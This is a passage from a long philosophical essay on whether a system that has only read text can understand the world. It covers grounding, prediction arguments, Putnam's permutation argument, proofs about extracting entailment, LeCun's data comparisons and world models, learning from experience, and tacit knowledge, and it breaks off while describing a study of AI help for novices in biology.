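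Suppose that developers ask a model for the capital of Australia. The fact that Canberra is the capital has led officials, journalists and schoolteachers to write that it is, so a model trained on their text may have an internal state that carries this information, which meets the first condition. But many people think the capital is Sydney, and the model sometimes gives that answer. The developers then train it further, rewarding correct answers. This strengthens the state associated with "Canberra" because Canberra is the capital. The state now has the function of carrying that information, so it meets the second condition. The account also allows for error, since a state can fail to perform its function.

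Schüle (2024), in *On the Semantics of Large Language Models*, doubts that such further training makes much difference to meaning, because it mostly adjusts a model's output, and earlier models without it handled language in similar ways. This objection is weaker than it looks, because the second condition concerns why a state persists, not how much it changes. A more serious difficulty for a reader of everything is that developers who reward correct answers give the model feedback on its own attempts, which reading alone does not provide.

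Coelho Mollo and Millière argue, more cautiously, that predicting text may sometimes be enough. Their example is a model that learns only from lists of moves in a board game. Whether a move is legal depends on where the pieces are, so an internal state that tracks the pieces improves the model's predictions, and training preserves it because it does. Researchers have found such states in these models, and changing them changes the predicted moves. But a complete list of moves determines the position exactly, so the example only shows what prediction can do in a domain where text leaves nothing out. The written record of yesterday's rain, by contrast, contains very little information about where each drop fell.

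One reader of Coelho Mollo and Millière's work objected that simple industrial controllers also have inner states that engineers selected because they guide successful behaviour. Coelho Mollo and Millière can accept that comparison, because they don't claim that only minds can have states with content. By their conditions, a camera or a robot body is neither necessary nor sufficient for a system's states to be about the world. For example, a model that takes in images may have learned only patterns of pixels if nothing in its training depended on what the images showed.

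### Predicting the culprit

Another argument is that predicting text well, as language models are trained to do, requires modeling whatever produced the text. In 2023 Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist of OpenAI, gave the example of a detective novel in which the detective names the culprit on the last page. A model that can predict the name must have interpreted the clues.

Suppose a detective novel has five suspects. When the culprit is about to be named, a model that has only noticed the suspects' names gives each a probability of 0.2, while a model that has worked out the solution might give the right name a probability of 0.9. Training favours the second model only slightly, because a novel of 100,000 words has about 125,000 tokens and the models' predictions differ at one of them. The advantage becomes substantial only because keeping track of who knew what, and who was where, also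 helps a model predict conversations, court reports and history books.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, argued in the same year that predicting a text can be harder than writing it. A chemist writing up an experiment only has to record what happened, but a model predicting the results from the method must work out what would happen, which may take more chemistry than the chemist knows.

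A model can also find easier ways to identify the culprit. It may have read a review that gives away the ending, or it may have noticed that the culprit in such books is rarely the first person the police suspect. These shortcuts are no longer enough as prediction approaches perfection, because the model must also predict the endings of books too new to have been reviewed. But real models are far from perfect predictors, and it takes experiments to find out how much they rely on shortcuts.

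Even a perfect predictor would be predicting what people write, so when most writers share a mistake, the best prediction repeats it. To predict text from many periods, a model may have to represent both what doctors once believed about fevers and what fevers are actually like, but training rewards it for representing the facts about fevers only where those facts affect the text.

Piantadosi and Hill defend a version of the argument in which text gives evidence about the human thought that produced it. Astronomers could infer gravity from the moon's movements because gravity produced them. Similarly, a learner might infer how concepts are related from sentences that people produced by using those concepts. Text preserves only a small part of what happens in a mind, but the argument could still hold. Mathematicians have shown that a series of single measurements can sometimes reveal the shape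 of a much more complicated system. For example, if someone records only one coordinate of an object moving along a looping path in three dimensions, plotting each reading against the ones shortly before it produces a loop of the same general kind.

Those theorems cover systems that follow fixed laws, and nobody has shown that minds and the texts they produce meet the conditions. The recovered shape may also be a smoothly stretched or bent version of the original, and it does not show whether the system was a planet or a pendulum.

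### Thinkers without senses

An older question is whether anything could think without ever having sensed something. Aristotle, Aquinas and Hume all held that human thought depends on the senses, though Aquinas made an exception for angels. Chalmers (2024), in *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?*, considers a "pure thinker", a being that thinks but has never been able to sense anything and has no mental images. In the eleventh century, Avicenna described a similar case, a man who comes into existence fully formed and floating in the air, with his eyes covered and his limbs apart so they do not touch. Avicenna thought the man would still be sure of his own existence.

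Chalmers argues that it seems possible to imagine a being that has never seen or touched anything, yet judges that one plus one is two and goes on to prove that there are infinitely many primes. He thinks that what we can imagine in this way is possible unless there is some reason to think otherwise, and he looks for such a reason in current theories of the mind. Some concepts, such as "red", do seem to depend on the senses, and others on the body or the thinker's surroundings. But to rule out such a being, a theory would have to show that every concept, including "two", depends on one of these things, and Chalmers finds no convincing case for that. He calls his arguments far from conclusive. They rely heavily on inferring what is possible from what we can imagine, which many philosophers distrust.

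A pure thinker could also think about itself, causes and laws, and whatever causes its thoughts. It could even consider a theory of physics, stated as the claim that certain quantities are related by certain laws. It could not fully grasp "red", "painful" or "loud", and perhaps not "walking" or "dancing". It could not think about Barack Obama or water in particular, because it would have no connection to them.

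The imagined reader is closer to what Chalmers calls a pure thinker/talker, a being that can take in and produce language as well as think. It can think about Obama and water because it gets the words from a community that has dealt with Obama and water. It can learn history and science from what others say, but it would have only a partial grasp of colours, bodily movements and perhaps space. Chalmers therefore holds that a reader without senses could think, though he does not argue that language models do.

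One might reply that text is itself a sense for such a reader. Chalmers says this depends on whether a sense is just an input channel or must also involve experience or picture-like representation. In *Text as a source of perceptual signal*, Yetman (2025) argues that perception begins when an agent responds to a signal from its environment, such as light, pressure waves or chemicals in the air. He says that text written by people carries enough information about the world to be another such signal, and that recent language models respond to it in the right way. He concludes that the models' symbols can be grounded without images or sound, but does not conclude that the models perceive.

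The comparison with light has a weak point. When a kettle starts to steam, the light from it changes whether or not anyone is paying attention, but text changes only if somebody notices the steam and writes about it, and that person may be mistaken or lying. Text can still carry information about kettles, as a witness's statement can, but only information that has passed through somebody's mind.

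### The same sentences about a different world

Much of what Chalmers's reader knows is structure, or how things are related rather than what they are like. In 1927 Bertrand Russell held that this is all anyone knows about the physical world outside the mind. The mathematician Max Newman replied a year later that such knowledge would amount to almost nothing. Any seven pebbles have the same structure as a family tree of seven people if one draws arrows between them in the right pattern, and the arrows can stand for any relation. So someone who knows only that some relation gives the world a certain structure knows little more than how many things the world contains.

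Putnam later used a similar point to argue against the idea that a set of true sentences could fix what its words refer to. In a language with three nouns and two verbs, speakers might accept "salt melts ice" and "ice covers the road" and reject every other sentence of the same form. The table gives the usual interpretation of their words and a second one that moves every label along by one.

| Word | Usual interpretation | Relabelled interpretation |
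|---|---|---|
| "salt" | salt | ice |
| "ice" | ice | the road |
| "road" | the road | salt |
| "melts" | relates salt to ice | relates ice to the road |
| "covers" | relates ice to the road | relates the road to salt |

In the relabelled interpretation, "salt melts ice" says that ice and the road stand in the relation now called "melts", which they do. "Ice covers the road" also remains true. "Ice melts salt" remains false, because that relation does not hold between the road and ice. The same relabelling works for a language of any size, as long as the nouns and verbs are reinterpreted together. A reader could know which sentences are true and which are false without being able to tell from them that "salt" refers to salt.

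One objection is that the new meaning of "melts" is absurd, because it pairs ice with the road only to make the sentences true. Most relabellings fail if words have to stand for relations that matter in nature, and Chalmers's reader can demand this because it has the concepts of cause and law. *Einleitung* (2025), the introduction to a German collection of Putnam's papers, explains his reply that any theory added to fix the interpretation will have several interpretations of its own, and so on without end. The sentence "words stand for natural relations" can therefore be relabelled too.

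Mandelkern and Linzen have a better reply. The text that a model reads has a history as well as patterns. People who mined salt and put it on their food used the word "salt", and their use of it shaped what others wrote. Ice did not play that part in the word's history, so the relabelled interpretation is wrong, even if no sentence in the text rules it out. Putnam would say that "history" and "cause" can be relabelled too. But on this view, the causes themselves connect the word to salt, without anyone first having to interpret a theory about causes.

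The argument also applies to people. If only sentences could fix reference, human words would be in the same position as a model's. *Structure and Categoricity* (2015) discusses the philosopher Charles Parsons's suggestion that people can say nothing deeper about their own language than that "salt" refers to salt, a statement a model can also produce.

The permutation argument does, however, show that relations between words are not enough for reference on their own. Piantadosi and Hill write that having the right relationships lets one determine what a concept refers to. This may be true of someone who can find a stamp by looking around for a thing that people buy and stick on letters. For a reader who cannot look, the history of the words has to determine what they refer to, and that history doesn't give the reader any way to recognise salt.

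### What a learner can extract in principle

Several computational linguists have tried to replace the thought experiments with proofs. In *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*, Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021) began with computer code, where programmers often include checks, called assertions, such as "assert x == 3". An assertion shows a reader that two expressions have the same value. The researchers let an idealised learner ask whether any two expressions were equal in any context, which gave it more information than any text would contain. They then asked whether the learner could represent each expression internally so that it could tell, without further questions, whether any two expressions have the same value in a given context.

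A learner with only text can work out which expressions have the same value, provided each expression has the same value wherever it makes sense, as "2+6" does in arithmetic. The learner goes through all possible strings in a fixed order, shortest first, and checks whether each one equals "2+6". It stops at the first that does, perhaps "8", and uses that string's position in the list to represent "2+6". For "5+3" it stops at the same string, so the two expressions get the same representation and the learner can treat them as equal. It can do this for every pair of expressions without any concept of a number.

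The proof fails when an expression's value can change with its context. Merrill and colleagues describe a family of simple programs that each check whether a number n is less than a hidden number M, which may be infinite. The learner has to know whether the check is true for every n. If it tries values of n up to 1,000 and the check is true each time, M could be infinite, or it could be 1,001, in which case the check fails for n = 1,001. However many values the learner tries, some finite M would have given the same answers.

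Merrill and colleagues take this as support for Bender and Koller, though they make no strong claims about English. The limit is real, but it has little to do with the difference between reading and acting, because someone who could run the programs and watch the results would also see only a finite number of answers. The proof also allows no mistakes in any context. If n could not exceed a million, about 20 well-chosen questions would be enough to find out everything that mattered about M. Perfect understanding doesn't allow such a restriction, whether someone only reads or can also run the programs.

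One sentence entails another if the second is true in every situation where the first is. In *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model*, Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen (2022) showed how to detect entailment from sentence probabilities, assuming speakers choose at random among the sentences they believe. They proved that sentence x entails sentence y exactly when p(xy) = p(xx), meaning that a speaker who has just said x is as likely to continue with y as to repeat x.

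Suppose that John is equally likely to have no cats, one cat or two, and that the only sentences are "John has no cats", "John has a cat" and "John has two cats". If he has two cats, the last two sentences are both true, and a speaker is equally likely to say either. The chance that the speaker says "two cats" twice is 1/3 × 1/2 × 1/2, or 1/12. The chance of "two cats" followed by "a cat" is also 1/12, and this equality shows that having two cats entails having a cat. The reverse entailment fails because the chance of "a cat" twice is 5/12, but the chance of "a cat" followed by "two cats" is only 1/12. A learner could find this out just by counting how often each pair of sentences occurs.

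Real speakers don't choose true sentences at random. They try to be informative and brief, as the philosopher Paul Grice argued, so they seldom repeat themselves. For speakers who follow these principles strictly, Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen derived a more complicated test:

p(xy) / p(x$) = p(yy) / p(y$)

Here $ marks the end of a text. Roughly, y has to be as redundant after x as it would be after itself.

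The test assumes that the model assigns every text its exact probability. A learner that estimated these probabilities by counting would need about 10 billion sentences for four-word sentences, roughly the number OpenAI's GPT-3 trained on in 2020. For ten-word sentences it would need about 10¹⁷, some thirty times the number of tokens that Villalobos and colleagues estimate are on the whole web. A neural network may need far fewer because it can generalise from texts it has seen to similar ones. But the test also uses the probability of saying the same sentence twice in a row, and such repetition is so rare in ordinary text that training does little to make the model's estimate accurate.

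All of this concerns relations between sentences. The sums about John have the same answers even if "cat" refers to dogs, so passing every test of entailment would show only that an ideal model grasps conceptual role, not that it grasps reference.

Merrill, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?*, applied the test to real models, including GPT-2 and several versions of Llama. They reported a correction to the earlier proof, because its test can misclassify a near-contradiction as an entailment. They also found that the models' probabilities separated entailed sentences from others better than chance on several standard datasets, and that better models were generally more accurate. But the direction was mostly the opposite of what the theory predicted. The theory assumed that people would avoid saying what already followed from their last sentence,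 whereas the models gave such sentences higher probabilities than others.

To find out why, Merrill and colleagues looked at books, encyclopedia articles, news and online reviews. Depending on the source, between 0.2% and 1.9% of sentences followed from the five before them, while the theory allowed for about one in 100,000 at most. Of the examples they examined, 44% repeated an earlier point and 36% gave a summary or conclusion. One restaurant reviewer, for instance, described at length what was wrong with some oysters and then added that they were disappointing. Merrill and colleagues suspect that explanations like this one reverse the test, because a conclusion is easier to state once the reasons for it have been given. They could not explain why sentences that depended on "and" and "or" mostly behaved as the original theory predicted.

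## The case that understanding comes from perceiving and acting

Entailment is a relation between sentences, so a reader can learn it without learning whether any of the sentences are true. People who hold the third view think that writing records only part of what people learn by looking at the world, handling things and seeing what happens. They disagree about what the reader misses most. LeCun emphasises how much information the senses deliver, while others emphasise trial and error or experiment.

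### What a four-year-old has seen

LeCun's best-known argument is a piece of arithmetic. LeCun (2025), in *SSL, JEPA, World Models and the Future of AI*, counts 30 trillion tokens in the training text of a large language model. At 3 bytes each, they come to 90 terabytes. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours. The two optic nerves have about 2 million fibres between them, and LeCun assumes that each carries 1 byte a second, which makes 2 megabytes a second:

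16,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 2 megabytes ≈ 115 terabytes

By these figures, the child has seen slightly more data than the model has read. LeCun concludes that a system has to learn from sensory data how the world works, and that text alone will never produce human-level AI.

LeCun gave the child a much bigger lead in an earlier version of this comparison, which he made in a 2024 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for Yann Lecun*).

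| | March 2024 | September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Training text | 10 trillion tokens | 30 trillion tokens |
| Bytes per token | 2 | 3 |
| Total text | 20 terabytes | 90 terabytes |
| Rate through the optic nerves | 20 megabytes a second | 2 megabytes a second |
| Total vision by age four | about 1,000 terabytes | about 115 terabytes |
| Vision divided by text | 50 | 1.3 |

Training sets had grown, but most of the change came from LeCun cutting his estimate of the optic nerves' data rate by a factor of ten. The lower estimate has better support. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model*, cite recordings from guinea-pig retinas that, scaled up to a human eye, give roughly 10 million bits a second, or about 2.5 megabytes a second for two eyes. But they repeat the old fifty-fold gap a few paragraphs later.

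The imagined reader cannot be short of data. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that the whole web holds 3,100 trillion tokens, or about 9,300 terabytes at 3 bytes per token. A person who lives to 80 and is awake for 16 hours a day takes in about 3,400 terabytes through the eyes, a little over a third as much.

The raw count also treats every byte as equally informative. A child who stares at a wall for an hour takes in 7 gigabytes but learns very little about the wall, because each moment looks almost exactly like the one before. Text repeats itself too, but much less. Xie and Alanwar describe a method that compresses a picture to a caption and a coarse numerical sketch, from which an image generator produces a realistic version. It needs about 0.003 bits per pixel, or fewer than 400 bytes for a picture of a million pixels. The result differs slightly from the original, and might be useless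 to someone who needed to know exactly where a cup was.

In an interview summarised in TeamDay's *Yann LeCun on AMI, World Models, and Why LLMs Aren't Enough*, LeCun replies that redundancy makes learning possible. A learner can predict the next moment from the last only because the two are related, and data with no redundancy would have no patterns to find. This is true, but text is also redundant enough for language models to have learned a great deal from it, so his reply doesn't explain why a terabyte of vision should be worth as much as a terabyte of text.

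Another criticism is that people seem to use very little of this information. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2024), Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister estimate that human behaviour carries about 10 bits a second across many tasks, while the senses take in about a billion. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds* (2026) explains this measure using the example of typing. It counts which key a typist hits, because that changes the text, but not how hard they hit it. A very fast typist produces about 10 characters a second, and English is so predictable that each character carries only about 1 bit. At 10 bits a second, everything a child did in four years of waking life would fit into 72 megabytes.

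But this limit measures what people do, and a child may learn much more from an afternoon of watching than their behaviour shows. Sauerbrei and Pruszynski, as reported by Xie and Alanwar, also argue that the limit applies to deliberate thought but not to the unconscious control of movement, which carries most of a person's information. A beginner at the piano, for example, has to learn how hard to press each key, which makes no difference to the letter when typing.

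Blind children are a more serious problem for LeCun's arithmetic. Dwarkesh Podcast's *The sample efficiency black hole* (2026) points out that blind and deaf people have the same general intelligence as everyone else, though they miss much of what others take in. Xie and Alanwar give old and rough estimates of a million bits a second for touch and 100,000 for hearing. By those figures, a blind four-year-old has taken in about 8 terabytes, less than a tenth of the text in LeCun's comparison. So understanding the world does not require a large volume of visual data. But blind children still reach for things, drop them and bump into them, so their development is not evidence that a child could understand the world without any perceiving or acting.

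### What AMI Labs is building

LeCun left Meta in late 2025, after 12 years as its chief AI scientist, and founded AMI (Advanced Machine Intelligence) Labs. According to Financial Express' *AI godfather Yann LeCun's AMI Labs raises $1 billion funding* (2026), the company raised $1.03 billion, and its chief executive, Alexandre LeBrun, warned that it would start with fundamental research and would not have a product within months.

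The company is building world models. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), LeCun describes a world model as something that takes the present state of the world and a possible action, and predicts the resulting state. A system with a good world model can plan by trying out sequences of actions on the model, comparing the predicted results with its goal, and choosing the sequence that comes closest.

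LeCun and his colleagues spent about ten years trying to train such a model to predict video pixel by pixel, as language models predict text, without much success. When a camera pans across a room, the earlier frames don't determine the pattern on the carpet that comes into view. A language model can handle uncertainty by giving a probability to each token in its vocabulary, but nobody knows a useful way to give a probability to every possible picture.

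LeCun's alternative is the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. One network, the encoder, turns the current camera image into a list of numbers, and does the same for the image a moment later. A second network predicts the later list from the earlier one and any action taken in between. Training reduces the difference between the predicted list and the real one. This favors an encoder that keeps what can be predicted, such as the path of a ball, and discards unpredictable detail, such as the texture of a carpet. Producing the same list for every scene would also make prediction trivial, so the training has to include something that forces the lists to differ.

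This method fits poorly with LeCun's arithmetic about the four-year-old, which counts every byte that reaches the brain as data. The system he wants to build would discard most of that data.

The clearest results come from papers by LeCun and academic colleagues, which do not present the systems as AMI products. Tech Times' *Yann LeCun's World Model Earns a Formal Proof* (2026) describes a theorem by David Klindt, LeCun and Randall Balestriero. The theorem shows that one kind of JEPA recovers the real quantities behind its data, such as an object's position and speed, if those quantities follow a bell curve and the data cover the possibilities roughly evenly. The recovered coordinates may be rotated relative to the real ones.

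They tested this on images of a simulated robot arm with two joints. When the images showed the arm in an even spread of positions, the model recovered the joint angles with a score of about 0.95, where 1 is perfect. When the images came from an arm pursuing a goal, which kept it to a narrow range of positions, the score never passed 0.5. A companion paper found current models of this type brittle.

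In October 2026 LeCun and Balestriero reported that a small model with the right data forms a better picture of the world than a language model 660 times larger, according to Cadot's *Yann LeCun tient peut-être la preuve que la taille d'un LLM* (2026). AMI has disclosed little about its progress, according to ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026), which summarises a TechCrunch report.

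### Why human text might cap a system at human knowledge

David Silver led the work on AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players, and Richard Sutton is a founder of reinforcement learning. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) argue that imitating people can make a system competent at many things but probably cannot take it far beyond human ability. Training on text rewards a model for matching what people wrote, so a better answer that no writer thought of counts as a mistake.

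Developers often train a model further by having people judge its answers, but Silver and Sutton think this has a similar limit. An expert who doesn't recognise a good new strategy will give it a low score, and the model will learn to avoid it. Silver and Sutton want the score to depend on what happens afterwards. For example, a health assistant's score could depend on whether the user's resting heart rate improves, rather than on what a doctor thinks of the advice. People can still supply the score if they report a consequence, such as whether a cake they ate was tasty, which is better evidence than a baker's opinion of the recipe.

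Silver and Sutton also imagine training a system on the human thought of earlier periods. It might have explained a physical problem by spirits if trained on the ideas of 5,000 years ago, or by Newton's mechanics if trained on those of 300 years ago. People got past each way of thinking by forming hypotheses, running experiments and changing their minds when the results disagreed. Silver and Sutton say a system that cannot do this will become "an echo chamber of existing human knowledge".

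Their main example of the alternative is AlphaProof, a mathematics program from Google DeepMind. It started with about 100,000 formal proofs by human mathematicians, then generated 100 million more by interacting with a program that checks proofs. It was the first program to reach medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

A reader of all text could know more than any person, because it could combine what different writers knew. For example, it could use a chemist's measurement to work on an engineer's problem that the chemist had never heard of. It would still know only what follows from what people had written, but that may be a lot. Kepler worked out that Mars moves in an ellipse largely from Tycho Brahe's written observations, although Tycho had to look at the sky to make them.

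AlphaProof is also an unusual case of learning from experience, because the rules that determine whether a proof is valid are themselves in print. A patient enough reader could therefore check its own proofs without outside help, but it could not work out a stranger's heart rate that way. Silver and Sutton's argument is strongest for facts like the heart rate, which do not follow from anything anyone has written down.

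### Passing on what people know and finding out what is true

Sutton likes to show what language models lack by playing a video of an infant crawling around a play area and examining toys (NUS News, *Experience beats knowledge*, 2025). The psychologist Alison Gopnik has spent decades studying how children learn from this kind of exploration. She sets out her view of language models in *Transmission Versus Truth, Imitation Versus Innovation* (2023), written with Eunice Yiu and Eliza Kosoy.

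Proponents of this view distinguish between passing on what other people know and finding out what is true. People need both. Someone had to discover fire, and later generations didn't have to rediscover it because the knowledge was passed on. A child can copy a false belief from an adult as faithfully as a true one, because copying doesn't involve checking the belief against the world. Finding out whether the belief is true requires other evidence, which children get by dropping things, taking them apart and trying again.

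Yiu and colleagues group language models with writing, printing and libraries, as ways for people to learn what others have already found out. *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (2025), by Henry Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, extends the comparison to markets and bureaucracies, which also condense what many people know into a form that others can use. The price of wheat, for instance, reflects the knowledge of thousands of buyers and sellers, but nobody thinks the price itself understands wheat. On this view, it is a mistake to treat a language model as an individual thinker, whether clever or stupid.

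In one of Yiu and colleagues' tests, people and models had to choose an object for drawing a circle without a compass. The choices included a ruler, which people associate with compasses, and a teapot, which has a round base. Children and adults did better on such problems than the models of the time. This is weak evidence about reading in general, since a reader could learn from text that teapots have round bases. The solution to this problem has also been in print for years now.

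The distinction is harder to dismiss, although it is not entirely sharp. Historians find out what is true mostly by reading. They notice, for example, that two witnesses could not have copied from each other, or that a letter mentions a town founded after the letter's supposed date. Someone who had read everything could make the same comparisons across all text. This works as long as somebody recorded an independent observation. If every document repeats one person's guess, comparing them will not reveal that the guess was wrong.

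### Knowing how, and knowing by making

The idea that people gain something from doing that they can't gain from being told predates these researchers' work. In a 1945 lecture, the British philosopher Gilbert Ryle described a clever chess player who tells a stupid one every rule and tactical maxim that comes to mind. The stupid player may memorise them all and still play stupidly, because he can't see which one fits the position. Ryle concluded that knowing how to do something is different from knowing that certain things are true.

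He supported this with a regress argument, which he repeated in *The Concept of Mind* (1949). Suppose that acting intelligently always meant consulting a maxim first. People can choose maxims well or badly, so choosing one intelligently would mean consulting another, and so on forever, and nobody would ever act. At some point a person must know how to act without consulting a maxim.

Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson defended the opposite view, which philosophers call intellectualism, in *Knowing How* (2001). They point out that the regress only arises if using knowledge means consulting it first. Somebody who knows that turning the knob opens the door usually just turns it. In their account, a person knows how to ride a bicycle if there is some way that they know to be a way to ride one. "Knowing how" then works like "knowing where" or "knowing when", which are plainly knowledge of facts.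 They also separate knowing how from ability, since a pianist who loses both arms still knows how to play but no longer can.

Stanley and Williamson argue that knowing how is knowing a fact, and facts are what text conveys best. Even so, people may be unable to get that fact from a book in the form they need. A person who watches a cyclist and hears "that is a way to ride a bicycle" learns a fact about a way of riding, but that alone does not teach them how to ride. Stanley and Williamson say the learner must also grasp the way practically, as something to do with their own legs and balance. Critics complain that this condition brings back Ryle's distinction under another name, and Stanley and Williamson say too little about it to settle the matter.

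A different tradition ties knowledge to making. The Italian philosopher Giambattista Vico argued in 1710 that people fully know only what they have made. In his view, geometry is certain because people construct its figures, while only God, who made nature, knows it completely. He thought people come closest to knowing nature through experiments, because an experimenter makes a small piece of nature happen. Vico's principle is too strong, since engineers who train neural networks make them but still struggle to explain how they work. Making something does show, however, that the maker knew enough to produce it.

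The British philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe gave a narrower version in *Intention* (1957). A man shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down everything he buys. If butter is on the list and the man buys margarine, the mistake is in what he did, and he can't correct it by changing the list. If the detective then writes down butter, the mistake is in the notes. The detective has to look to know what is happening, whereas the man knows what he is doing because he decided to do it. The imagined reader has at best the detective's notes. It might also find the man's list, but would learn from it only what he intended. The man's kind of knowledge covers only a person's own actions, so it is a small part of all knowledge.

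### What an agent can do that a reader cannot

The arguments so far point to four differences between a reader and an agent. One is that an agent can choose what to observe. An agent that wonders whether the ice is thinner near a drain can go and look, while a reader has to hope that somebody else checked and wrote down the answer. A reader can choose which document to open next, but the choice does not affect what the document says, and someone who has read everything has no choices left. How much an agent gains depends on how it chooses. The robot arm that pursued a goal, for example, produced the less useful images.

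An agent can also learn by changing things and observing the result. Suppose householders put salt on the iciest paths, and a reader finds records of which paths were salted and where people fell. More people may have fallen on the salted paths, even though the salt prevented some falls. An agent can salt every second path, however icy each one is, and compare the number of falls. A reader can learn from such a comparison if someone has reported it, so the agent has this advantage only when the right experiment is missing from the record.

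The results of an action can show agents that they were wrong. A driver who expects salt to clear a road at minus 25 degrees will find the ice still there. Text can correct a reader too, but training corrects a language model's predictions about what the writer wrote next, not about what happened on the road. A document that refutes a reader's mistaken idea can exist only if somebody else had the same idea or happened to record the relevant fact.

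Repeated correction builds skill. A person learning to skate adjusts to their own weight, their own ankles and the ice under them, and no manual could have recorded these adjustments because they differ for each learner. Stanley and Williamson disagree with Ryle about whether someone who has only read about skating lacks knowledge or merely an ability. If Stanley and Williamson are right, the reader's understanding is incomplete. If Ryle is right, the reader could know every fact about skating and would fail only the requirement to be able to use that knowledge.

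### Whether an agent needs a body

Much of this also applies to a program that has no contact with the physical world. Ma and Narayanan (2026) argue in *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment* that a system needs to interact with some reality outside its symbols, but that this reality can be digital. They use "embodiment" to mean presence in physical space. Grounding only requires that the outside reality behave consistently and independently of the symbols.

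They define intelligence as having motivation, predicting well, understanding causes and learning from experience, and ask what each requires. Language models show that a system can predict well without grounding, but motivation needs grounding because a system that only predicts symbols has no reason to prefer one outcome to another. Understanding causes requires acting and observing what changes, and learning from experience requires results that the system can rank as better or worse. They argue that none of this requires a body.

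Their example is a language model that browses the internet, runs code, keeps notes and must earn a set sum of money by a deadline. It might sell software or data processing, see which brings in more, and do more of that. A person helps by moving money and getting past bot checks, but the ideas have to come from the model. Such an agent would choose, intervene, receive correction and acquire some skills without arms or eyes.

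The conclusion depends heavily on the definition of intelligence. If the definition includes learning from experience, a system that has only read is unintelligent, however well it reasons. But the argument against needing a body does not rely on this definition, and LeCun partly agrees with that argument. In the Fridman interview, he said that intelligence needs grounding in some reality, which could be simulated.

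Simulations again make it hard to draw a sharp line between reading and acting. What happens in a simulated world follows from its code, so a patient enough reader of the code could work out the result of every action without taking any. An agent that practises there also learns the programmers' idea of physics, including their mistakes. Acting on the internet is different because the results depend partly on real people, such as customers who can refuse to buy.

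Ma and Narayanan concede that an agent without a body might lack physical intuition, the feel for how things fall, slide and break, but they say that intelligence does not require it. Even if they are right, an agent without this intuition would not understand everything.

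## What the written record leaves out

An agent gains less from looking and trying if somebody has already done so and written down the result. If people had recorded everything they knew, someone who had read all text would lack only what nobody had yet found out. But people often know things that they can't easily describe or don't think worth mentioning.

### Skill that nobody wrote down

The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi used the term "tacit knowledge" for some of what the written record leaves out, and summed up the idea as "we can know more than we can tell". A cyclist who starts to fall to the left steers to the left. Polanyi worked out that, for a given angle of lean, the sharpness of the turn has to vary inversely with the square of the speed, so a cyclist at half the speed must turn four times as sharply. Hardly any cyclist knows this rule, and learning it doesn't help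 a beginner stay upright.

In *The TEA Set* (1974), the British sociologist Harry Collins looked for tacit knowledge in laboratory physics by following the spread of the transversely excited atmospheric (TEA) laser, a carbon dioxide laser that worked at normal air pressure. A Canadian defence laboratory announced it in early 1970. Other teams had not got above about half that pressure, because at higher pressures the current tends to jump through the gas in a single arc instead of spreading evenly. The equipment cost £2,000 at most, and someone who had built a simple version before could build another in a few days.

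In the summer of 1971 Collins found seven British laboratories that had built such a laser or were trying to. He interviewed the scientists there, and later those at the North American laboratories that had supplied the technique. Several had tried to build the laser from written sources alone, but none had succeeded, even with unpublished reports. The laboratories that succeeded had learned from people who already had a working laser, through visits, phone calls or exchanges of staff. Collins also heard of two attempts to learn from someone who "had all the particulars" but had never built one, and both failed.

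Secrecy explains some of the gaps in the written record. Scientists published early articles mainly to claim priority, and some answered visitors' questions truthfully but volunteered nothing. But often the laser's builders didn't know which details mattered. In Physics Today's *Q&A Harry Collins on acquiring and using scientific knowledge*, Collins gives the example of the wire between the top electrode and the capacitor, which stores charge. Anyone who had visited a working laser built a frame to hold the capacitor close to the electrode. People working from a circuit diagram, which doesn't give the lengths of wires, naturally put the heavy capacitor on the bench, which made the wire too long for the laser to work.

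Instructions could also be stricter than necessary. One laboratory passed on equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that the electrodes needed very precise machining, which a British team found impossibly difficult. Another British team built a working laser with electrodes filed roughly to shape, and an American team built one with lengths of aluminium banister rail.

Collins admitted that a new experimental device was an unusually good place to find tacit knowledge, and he did not claim that nobody could ever build the laser from print. But he also found the problem outside laser building. In *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (2001), he describes a Russian measurement of a property of sapphire that Western scientists first repeated in 1999, about twenty years later and after several years of trying. He attributes at least some of the delay to missing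 tacit knowledge.

Collins later divided tacit knowledge into three kinds in *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010; reviewed in Taber, 2013). People could write down the first kind but haven't, because they are keeping it secret or don't realise it matters. The length of the laser's wire was knowledge of this kind until Collins and others described it, and the imagined reader would now know it. The second kind, such as the cyclist's balance, depends on the human body. The third kind belongs to a society rather than to any one person, and Collins thinks nobody could write it down. For example, cycling in traffic requires a sense of what drivers in a particular city expect, which people pick up by living there.

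Collins had made a similar argument about algebra in 1974. The letter *x* can stand for any number, but for the same number throughout an equation. A capital X may mean something else, while the colour of the ink makes no difference. Anyone who tries to write out all such rules ends up with something like a list of every past use of *x*, which Collins said could not guide future use. Language models are close to a test of this claim, because they learn from a very large collection of past uses and use *x* correctly in equations that nobody has written before. So a large enough record can convey some rules that nobody could state in full, although it may convey less about city traffic, where much of what cyclists and drivers communicate is never put into words.

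### Beginners in a laboratory

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether advice from AI models helps beginners with practical work. They recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, who had little or no laboratory experience. Of these, 77 chosen at random could use the internet and the leading AI models of the time, and the other 76 could use only the internet, with AI tools blocked. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants attended up to 39 four-hour sessions and worked on five biology tasks. Their only training was in safety and, beforehand, in how to use AI models. They received a goal for each task but no method, and could try as often as they liked.

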